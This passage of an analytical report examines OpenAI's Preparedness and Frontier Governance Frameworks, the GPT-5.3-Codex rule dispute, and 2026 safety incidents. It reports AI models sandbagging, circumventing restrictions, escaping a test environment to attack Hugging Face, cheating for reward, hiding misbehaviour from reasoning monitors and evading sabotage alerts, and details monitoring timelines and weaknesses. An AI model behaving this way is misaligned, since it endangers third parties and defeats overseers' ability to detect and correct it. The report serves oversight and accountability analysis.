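A bound for sandbagging would also have to allow for deliberate wrong answers. On another laboratory test in the Astra card, the adjusted score was 45.4% and the threshold was 54%. If Astra had concealed 19% of its ability there, the share OpenAI measured when Astra was told to do so on the other test, its real score would have been about 56%, above the threshold. There is no evidence that it did, and a score above the threshold would not have changed its rating, because OpenAI was already treating it as High in biology.

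Treating a model as High or Critical because OpenAI cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold is a different kind of caution from guarding against sandbagging. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and said that further studies of whether AI helps people in a laboratory might change its mind. The doubt was about what good test scores mean in the real world, not about whether the model had concealed its ability. The precaution still gives some protection against sandbagging, because once OpenAI applies the safeguards for High, a model cannot avoid them by appearing to fall below that level.

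The protection does not cover thresholds that OpenAI rules out. OpenAI decided that Astra was not Critical in biology because it did not score above the threshold on any of the four current tests for that level. It also decided that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement, a category in which OpenAI had used Monorepo-Bench to assess GPT-5.5. One way to check whether Astra was holding back in those tests would be to fine-tune it to bring out what it can do, as METR suggested in 2025. In the Astra card, OpenAI still lists fine-tuning among the methods that might reveal more ability than its tests found.

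## The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute and the loss-of-control tiers of May 2026

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying it was the company's first model to reach High in the cybersecurity category of the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. Within a week, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of having skipped these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy.

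OpenAI had based the rating on three tests. Each measures a skill that the company had found in past cyberattacks that caused severe harm: finding advanced weaknesses, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. It improved most in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for High, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

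OpenAI's own staff were also using the model. OpenAI did not publish how many did, but it did not argue that their use was too small to count as "large-scale". The dispute was therefore about whether a High rating was enough to trigger the requirement.

### Two readings of the cybersecurity row

The row has columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, where they link long-range autonomy to OpenAI's warning about models that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring. In the safeguards column, OpenAI calls for misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy.

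The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, read the safeguards column literally. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued that the High rating triggered the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have met it. OpenAI applied the risk column's condition to the safeguards column too. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

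There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's reading. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each entry should address a risk in its row. Misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls, which OpenAI describes as arising together with autonomy. The condition also makes practical sense, because a model that can find weaknesses in software but loses track of its goal after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long campaign of sabotage.

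But several parts of the framework fit the Midas Project's reading better:

- OpenAI applies the security and misuse entries in the same column to any model it treats as High. Nothing in the column suggests that the misalignment entry works differently.
- Long-range autonomy is a Research Category with no threshold. On OpenAI's reading, a firm requirement would depend on a condition that the company has not defined precisely enough to test.
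- One of the five claims OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If a model without that autonomy needed no misalignment safeguards in the first place, the claim would have almost no use in this row.
- Read literally, the framework's entry for long-range autonomy also asks for a misalignment report on the strength of a High rating alone.

The entry for undermining safeguards raises a further problem for OpenAI. For a High model, it calls for safeguards robust to any ability to undermine them that testers have discovered, and it does not mention autonomy either. Apollo Research had scored GPT-5.3-Codex at 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The tests were short, and Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, so they showed ability and not propensity. The entry covers ability alone, although OpenAI lists the safeguards only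 as a "potential response".

Overall, the text better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but readers could not have been sure of that from the row alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

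The two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have written a Safeguards Report claiming that the model lacked autonomy, based on evidence it already had. SAG would then have had to decide whether that evidence showed that the risk was sufficiently minimised. According to OpenAI, SAG did confirm that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, but that is an easier finding to make because a lack of evidence for autonomy can support it. If SAG had found the evidence insufficient for a full report, OpenAI would have needed another claim, and by its own account its monitoring of internal use was not adequate to support one.

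### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy

OpenAI relied on its substitute tests for long-range autonomy and on its experts' judgement. Some outside evidence supported its conclusion. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, gave GPT-5.3-Codex multi-stage attacks to carry out under realistic constraints, and the model completed none.

The score on the simulated networks is also weaker evidence of autonomy than it appears. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. A model that succeeded in 5% of its attempts would have a 56% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The networks also lacked the defenders a well-protected target would have, and they had fewer distractions than a real network.

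Other evidence, however, suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously for long periods. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that it was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI itself wrote that the network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project noted that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

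The definitions are a bigger problem for OpenAI than any single result. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a "High" threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. These are nearly the same ability, though long-range autonomy also includes manipulating people when an attack requires it. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole attacks, so it is hard to see how it could have ruled out long-range autonomy.

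OpenAI assumed the model had reached High in cybersecurity because it could not show otherwise, but assumed the model fell short on autonomy because nobody had demonstrated that ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

The argument returned in July 2026, after newer OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models reportedly worked by themselves for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, that at least one of them clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked "so where are the safeguards now". His point means that OpenAI could no longer easily rely on its narrower reading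 for the newer models, though it does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

OpenAI had promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. Six months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

### How SB 53 made the wording a legal matter

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Johnston called the law's floor very low because companies can largely choose what they promise.

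Under SB 53, the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Before the law, such a company mainly risked criticism. If OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI had not put them in place, it might have broken the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. In the reply Nolan reported, it disputed what the row meant but did not argue that the Preparedness Framework fell outside SB 53.

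The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, and no court appears to have ruled on what the row means.

California did act over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes a formal investigation of that incident alongside wider monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law. The state sued OpenAI in November. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but its case centres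 on how OpenAI tested and contained experimental models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may explain the reliance on older laws. SB 53 may therefore have been more relevant to the dispute over a table entry than to the attack by OpenAI's models.

### The three loss-of-control tiers

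On 28 May 2026, nearly four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. For the European Union, it is the public summary of a separate safety and security framework. Anthropic had similarly separated its legal compliance document from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy before SB 53 took effect.

The new document weakened the legal force of the disputed row, because a breach of the Preparedness Framework is no longer automatically a breach of the framework OpenAI has designated under the law. The Preparedness Framework could still matter legally, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and a false description might count as misleading.

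The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers a model acting by itself in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers:

| Tier | Autonomy | Deception and avoiding detection | OpenAI's examples |
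|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of experts | Has basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Can understand that it is in an evaluation if prompted; may subtly underperform when instructed |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning | Inserts hidden flaws that survive expert review; exploits gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive |
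| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control | Carries out detailed plans undetected; acquires resources against active countermeasures |

OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The scope of this exception is unclear because none of the tiers mentions self-improvement by name. OpenAI may have meant the passages on expert-level work in Tier 2 and superhuman work in Tier 3, which loosely resemble the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds for self-improvement.

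Each tier combines autonomy with deception, much as OpenAI's reading of the cybersecurity row combined hacking ability with autonomy. This is sensible because a model that can both work alone and hide what it is doing is more dangerous than one that can do only one. But OpenAI does not explain how to place a model whose abilities are uneven. If a model must meet the whole description to enter a tier, one that can work unaided for weeks but is easy to catch would stay in Tier 1, and so would one that can evade every monitor but cannot finish a long project.

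When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning missed most of its deliberate errors. That is close to the stealth described in Tier 2. Whether Astra belongs in that tier would then depend on how its work compares with an expert's on long tasks and how many kinds of evaluation it could evade.

### Comparing the tiers with the Research Categories

The tiers give levels to several dangers that the Preparedness Framework leaves without any.

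| Research Category | Where it appears in the tiers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | In all three, rising from tasks with many steps to long independent work | A test, or a length of task, for each level |
| Sandbagging | Underperformance on instruction in Tier 1; evading several evaluation methods in Tier 2 | Propensity, and how much underperformance counts |
| Undermining safeguards | Hidden flaws and gaps in monitoring in Tier 2; evasion that monitors cannot rule out in Tier 3 | Propensity, and a rate of detection |
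| Autonomous replication | Acquiring resources against countermeasures in Tier 3 | Any mention of a model copying itself, and any earlier warning level |
| Nuclear and radiological | In the separate weapons category | Tier 2 and Tier 3 descriptions that go beyond biological and chemical threats |

The tiers are almost entirely about ability, and their largest omission is propensity, which is part of the Preparedness Framework's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions even when nobody had given it a goal, and that in some cases it reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Tier 1 mentions underperformance only when a model is told to underperform, and Tier 2 describes a model that can reliably avoid detection. A model that sandbags without being told to, but can't reliably hide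 it, fits neither description well, although its behaviour is an important warning.

OpenAI has also not published a way to measure which tier a model is in. It says it runs automated tests on its models, with preset thresholds that indicate when a model may have entered a new tier, but it names no tests or thresholds for loss of control. Words such as "reliably" and "sustained" are open to the kind of disagreement that arose in February.

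Tier 3 improves on the Preparedness Framework's response to undermining safeguards, which covers only what testers have discovered. A model can meet Tier 3's stealth description when monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control, even if testers have not caught it doing so.

### What a tier requires of OpenAI

OpenAI does not attach particular safeguards to any loss-of-control tier. It reviews the tiers when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, and if the risk is too high, it will not deploy the model without further measures. It may also ask outsiders to stress-test safeguards for a model near a new tier, but it does not commit to this.

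If OpenAI placed a new coding agent in Tier 2, it could decide that its existing monitoring made the risk acceptable, write down why, and deploy the agent without adding safeguards. The Preparedness Framework is stricter about an agent with High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. Even on OpenAI's narrower reading, large-scale internal use of such an agent would require misalignment safeguards and a Safeguards Report with evidence that they work.

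The difference is greater at the top level. The Frontier Governance Framework describes Tier 3 for cyber offence in nearly the same terms as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it has no equivalent of the halt to development that a Critical rating triggers.

In September 2026, the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, this time by not using the tiers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project also objected that OpenAI had published no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

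The complaint about missing tiers is the weaker of the two. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier, with set measures for each tier. OpenAI's wording is looser. The company estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and does not list measures for each tier.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report that accompanies a new model. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra contain much of the relevant evidence, including tests of sandbagging and undermining safeguards, but no conclusion about how great a risk of loss of control that evidence implies.

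The public will probably learn even less about models used only inside OpenAI. The Frontier Governance Framework covers only some of these models. SB 53 requires companies to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. If the February dispute arose today over an internal model, California officials might see OpenAI's reasoning, but the Midas Project probably would not.

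A law that holds companies to their own promises can also encourage them to promise less. OpenAI's disputed row used the word "require", so a watchdog could cite it within days of a release. It is harder to show that a company has broken a framework full of phrases like "where appropriate". There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the looser wording for this reason, and some caution is reasonable when assessment methods are new. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also has to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, which is a useful discipline. In February, by contrast, it announced its narrower reading in a note near the end of a system card.

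### Two definitions of severe harm

The Frontier Governance Framework also sets a lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, with a financial threshold more than a hundred times lower. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

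If an AI agent sabotaged a hospital network and caused 300 deaths, the event would therefore fall well within the newer framework. The older framework would not count it as severe harm unless it also gravely injured thousands of people or did enormous economic damage. A Safeguards Report has to address only severe harm, so it could leave such an event out.

The capability thresholds did not fall along with the bar for harm. For biological and chemical weapons, Tier 2 and Tier 3 repeat almost word for word the High and Critical thresholds, which OpenAI set with thousands of casualties in mind. A model could give experts minor help with an attack that killed 300 people and still be in Tier 1.

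## Safeguard failures in summer 2026 and the first model rated Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its models worked around their restrictions. In August it announced that another model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. By early September it had rated Astra Critical and released it.

### Two incidents inside OpenAI

The first incident involved a general-purpose model that OpenAI had designed to work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how, during limited internal use, the model often kept looking for ways around restrictions that blocked its task. OpenAI paused access to the model.

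This behaviour fits the category of undermining safeguards. It also illustrates the phrase "over time" in that definition, because OpenAI found that steps that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem. The company wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the original situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay. Safeguards designed around known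 failures may also miss new ones.

In this account, OpenAI mentions neither the Preparedness Framework nor the model's rating under it. If the model was High in any Tracked Category, the framework's "potential response" was a safeguards case that would hold up against the behaviour OpenAI had discovered. The new tests and monitor could have supplied much of the evidence for that case.

In a second, more serious incident in July, several OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces most of the activity to a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in and said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review.

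The break-in also fits the categories of undermining safeguards and, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued, long-range autonomy. The models were trying too hard to score well, so it was not sandbagging in the usual sense. The causes OpenAI named included cheating for reward and persisting with seemingly impossible tasks. A score raised by cheating can also mislead testers, but the framework's responses to sandbagging are based on the assumption that a model's real ability is higher than its score.

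The framework may have required very little in this case. It calls for misalignment safeguards when a model rated High in cybersecurity is deployed internally at large scale, but OpenAI has not said whether a test counts as deployment. The framework makes safeguards during development compulsory only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had given a High cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, but its summary of the incident gives no rating for the research model.

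The framework's response to undermining safeguards applies once OpenAI discovers the behaviour in a High model, whether or not the model is deployed. This rule is of little use if the people who notice the behaviour do not tell the people who apply it. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw signs of agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the communication or understand its significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an alert in June did not stop the tests either. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

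### Why OpenAI was not monitoring the model

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning. It used them on most work by internal coding agents and on many of its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, was blunter, calling close watch on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

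OpenAI had also left out many of the protections it gives customers, to find out what the models could do. This follows the framework's approach to elicitation, in which testers use versions of a model that rarely refuse. But testing a misaligned model with few safeguards can itself be dangerous. OpenAI could have removed the refusals and kept the monitors, since a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff does not stop the model from showing its full ability.

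OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in a similar test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Good behaviour in a product is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a test with fewer safeguards.

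### Astra's Critical rating

Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests.

A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

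By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its own experts supervised the tests but could not give the model ideas or direct its research. OpenAI reported that Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a hardened browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Astra also successfully attacked a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, the outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI had to judge whether successes against a few were enough, and it cautiously decided that they were.

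OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused a good deal of work, but not all of it. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

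| | OpenAI's actions, August to early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; a large training run for future versions of Astra, until 28 August; Astra work that did not meet new security requirements; some small experimental runs, still on hold on 1 September |
| Continued | Smaller-scale training and tests; Astra work that met the new requirements; other research and work on products |
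| Published | Announcements about the possible rating, the new measures and the final rating; a system card with a summary of the Safeguards Report |

Whether this complied with the framework depends on when OpenAI "specified" its Critical safeguards. The company had to specify them before it resumed work, but it did not have to finish building them. If the security requirements announced on 7 August were the specification, the compulsory halt ended almost immediately, and the later pauses went further than the framework required. If they were not, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development, including the work it allowed to continue. OpenAI's August announcements described the requirements in general terms and did not identify any of them as its Critical standard, so outsiders could not tell whether it had complied.

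On a literal reading, the halt might not have applied until 1 September, when OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical. OpenAI had restarted the large training run four days earlier, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It deserves some credit for acting on a suspicion instead of waiting for the formal rating. But it is hard to say how much of the pause was due to Astra, because OpenAI also attributed the pause to the break-in.

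Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, but dropped the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. This objection also applies to OpenAI's rule on halting, but it is weaker for a pause of a few weeks than for an indefinite one.

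The published summary of the Safeguards Report covers misuse and unauthorised action by Astra itself, the latter in internal development as well as release. This is a clear advance on the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose list of remaining risks covered only misuse. However, OpenAI describes the new external monitor for misaligned behaviour but gives no detection rate or pass mark, and it warns that the monitor may miss such behaviour and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

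The card is also relevant to the February dispute. In it, OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for Astra's internal deployment because of the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. Citing both conditions is consistent with OpenAI's narrower reading of the cybersecurity row, but Astra's internal deployment required safeguards under either reading.

### The August measures

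OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out three safeguards for the company's more capable models. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour so that staff can respond, alignment makes harmful actions less likely, and security measures limit what a model can reach.

These safeguards correspond closely to four of the framework's five claims about misaligned models. Monitoring supports system oversight, security supports system architecture, and alignment covers both alignment claims. The fifth claim is lack of autonomous capability, which OpenAI could hardly claim for its strongest models after July. OpenAI also describes the three safeguards as reinforcing one another, which is stricter than the framework's rule that "one or more" claims can be enough.

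OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol. This rule would probably have covered the tests that led to the break-in. It has applied to all use of Astra with tools since 7 August.

The monitoring system first uses detectors that need little computing power to find warning signs in a model's internal activity. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A model could therefore continue for an hour if both steps take the full time. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown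 automatic in severe cases.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, though the amount varies considerably between tasks. This substantial overhead gives OpenAI a reason to monitor selectively, as it did before July.

The policy for alignment is less definite. OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training but did not say how much would be enough to continue a run. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That would help safeguards keep up with fast-moving agents but increase the risk of collusion, which the framework lists as a way of undermining safeguards.

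### Astra's misalignment rates

OpenAI's main evidence about how Astra would likely behave inside the company came from the simulated coding tasks it had also used to measure evaluation awareness. A monitor graded each response on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting stored data without asking. Neither model received a level 4, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

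The OpenAI system card gives these rates for the simulation and for several other tests, most of which OpenAI designed to be difficult and ran without its usual safeguards:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flag at level 3 or above in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Flag at level 1 or 2 in simulated internal coding | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
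| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits infrastructure during very hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The counts behind the first row are small: 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. If we treat the flags as independent events, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%. But the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one serious case, Astra weakened a safeguard on software releases to carry out a user's request, the sort of behaviour the framework's undermining-safeguards category describes.

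A bigger problem is that the monitor judged misalignment by reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so flags may have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. The tests of attempted circumvention are less vulnerable to this problem because testers can look at what the model did. OpenAI also wrote the reviewer and warning tests after Astra finished training, so the model could not have learned to pass those particular tests.

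In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. The framework's claim of instruction alignment also covers vague instructions, and Astra was much less reliable with those. AISI found no unprompted sabotage of AI safety research.

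### What OpenAI could see in Astra's reasoning

OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how much a monitor can learn from Astra's written reasoning. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning and leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

Monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning generally did better, and OpenAI uses them in practice. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. The danger may therefore be mostly limited to misbehaviour that Astra can carry out without written reasoning, though the range of such tasks has grown. Actions are also poor evidence of some kinds of misbehaviour, such as deliberate underperformance, which Astra could mostly conceal when told to.

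In another test, OpenAI told Astra to commit sabotage secretly, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in security staff. The second half of the 30-minute procedure depends on that alert. The result again shows ability rather than propensity, but it weakens any safety argument that relies mainly on monitoring.

Because OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection, it was confident enough in Astra's improved behaviour to release the model despite these findings. The decision depends mostly on the kind of claim that Stein-Perlman had found most worrying in 2025, and the evidence for that claim comes largely from tests that Astra sometimes recognised. OpenAI warned that if later models showed similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promised not to accept a further decline beyond "a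 limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but did not specify the limit.

### Why OpenAI wanted to go beyond the framework

In its August announcement, OpenAI called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its main reason was that developing and testing models internally had become riskier as the models grew more capable. The 2025 text mostly covers capability thresholds and deployment, and at the High level much of it applies only once OpenAI is ready to deploy a model. The break-in happened during testing, which those provisions barely address. OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and it later began using safety cases for training.

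The framework provisions most relevant to the July incidents were about 15 months old. The Research Categories, Safeguards Reports and claims about misaligned models all come from the April 2025 revision, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the framework as dating from 2023.

There was also a dispute about who would carry out the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. By this account, OpenAI divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, apparently without job losses, and made different people responsible for biological and cybersecurity risks, describing the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

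An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had not disbanded the team. The spokesperson said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the reply to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

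Both sides describe much the same division of work but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had a complete view. Having every leader report to Jain may partly make up for that. The three areas the spokesperson listed are the framework's Tracked Categories. The statement did not say who was responsible for sandbagging, undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, which can affect all three categories.

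## Safety cases for training, from September 2026

On 20 September 2026, 17 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's 18 November post on how it handles models from training to release. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires a halt after a Critical rating, but this pause was a response to something a model had done.

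On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now it is asking for less.

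Reinforcement learning needs its own safeguards because the model acts while it is still learning. It may write code, use tools and try thousands of tasks, and it can learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. A frontier training run therefore resembles an internal deployment of a model whose safety training may be unfinished.

### The three parts of the proposal

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls them initial and expects them to change. Its other posts from the autumn give a fair idea of what each part involves in practice.

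The main technical safeguard is containment. OpenAI now trains frontier models in an environment with no live internet connection, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of isolation around it. OpenAI used a large amount of computing power to have its strongest models attack these boundaries. The models found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate, and OpenAI strengthened its defences.

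This is better evidence than a record of good behaviour, because the attacking models were trying to escape. But a successful training run should produce a model more capable than the ones that tested its containment, so a safety argument that was sound when the run started may no longer hold by the end. This is a good reason to require documentation before a run continues as well as before it starts. OpenAI says its strongest models now test the containment continually.

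Operational practices cover what people do with information from their tools. Better isolation would not have fixed the poor communication inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Staff can use it to act on a warning.

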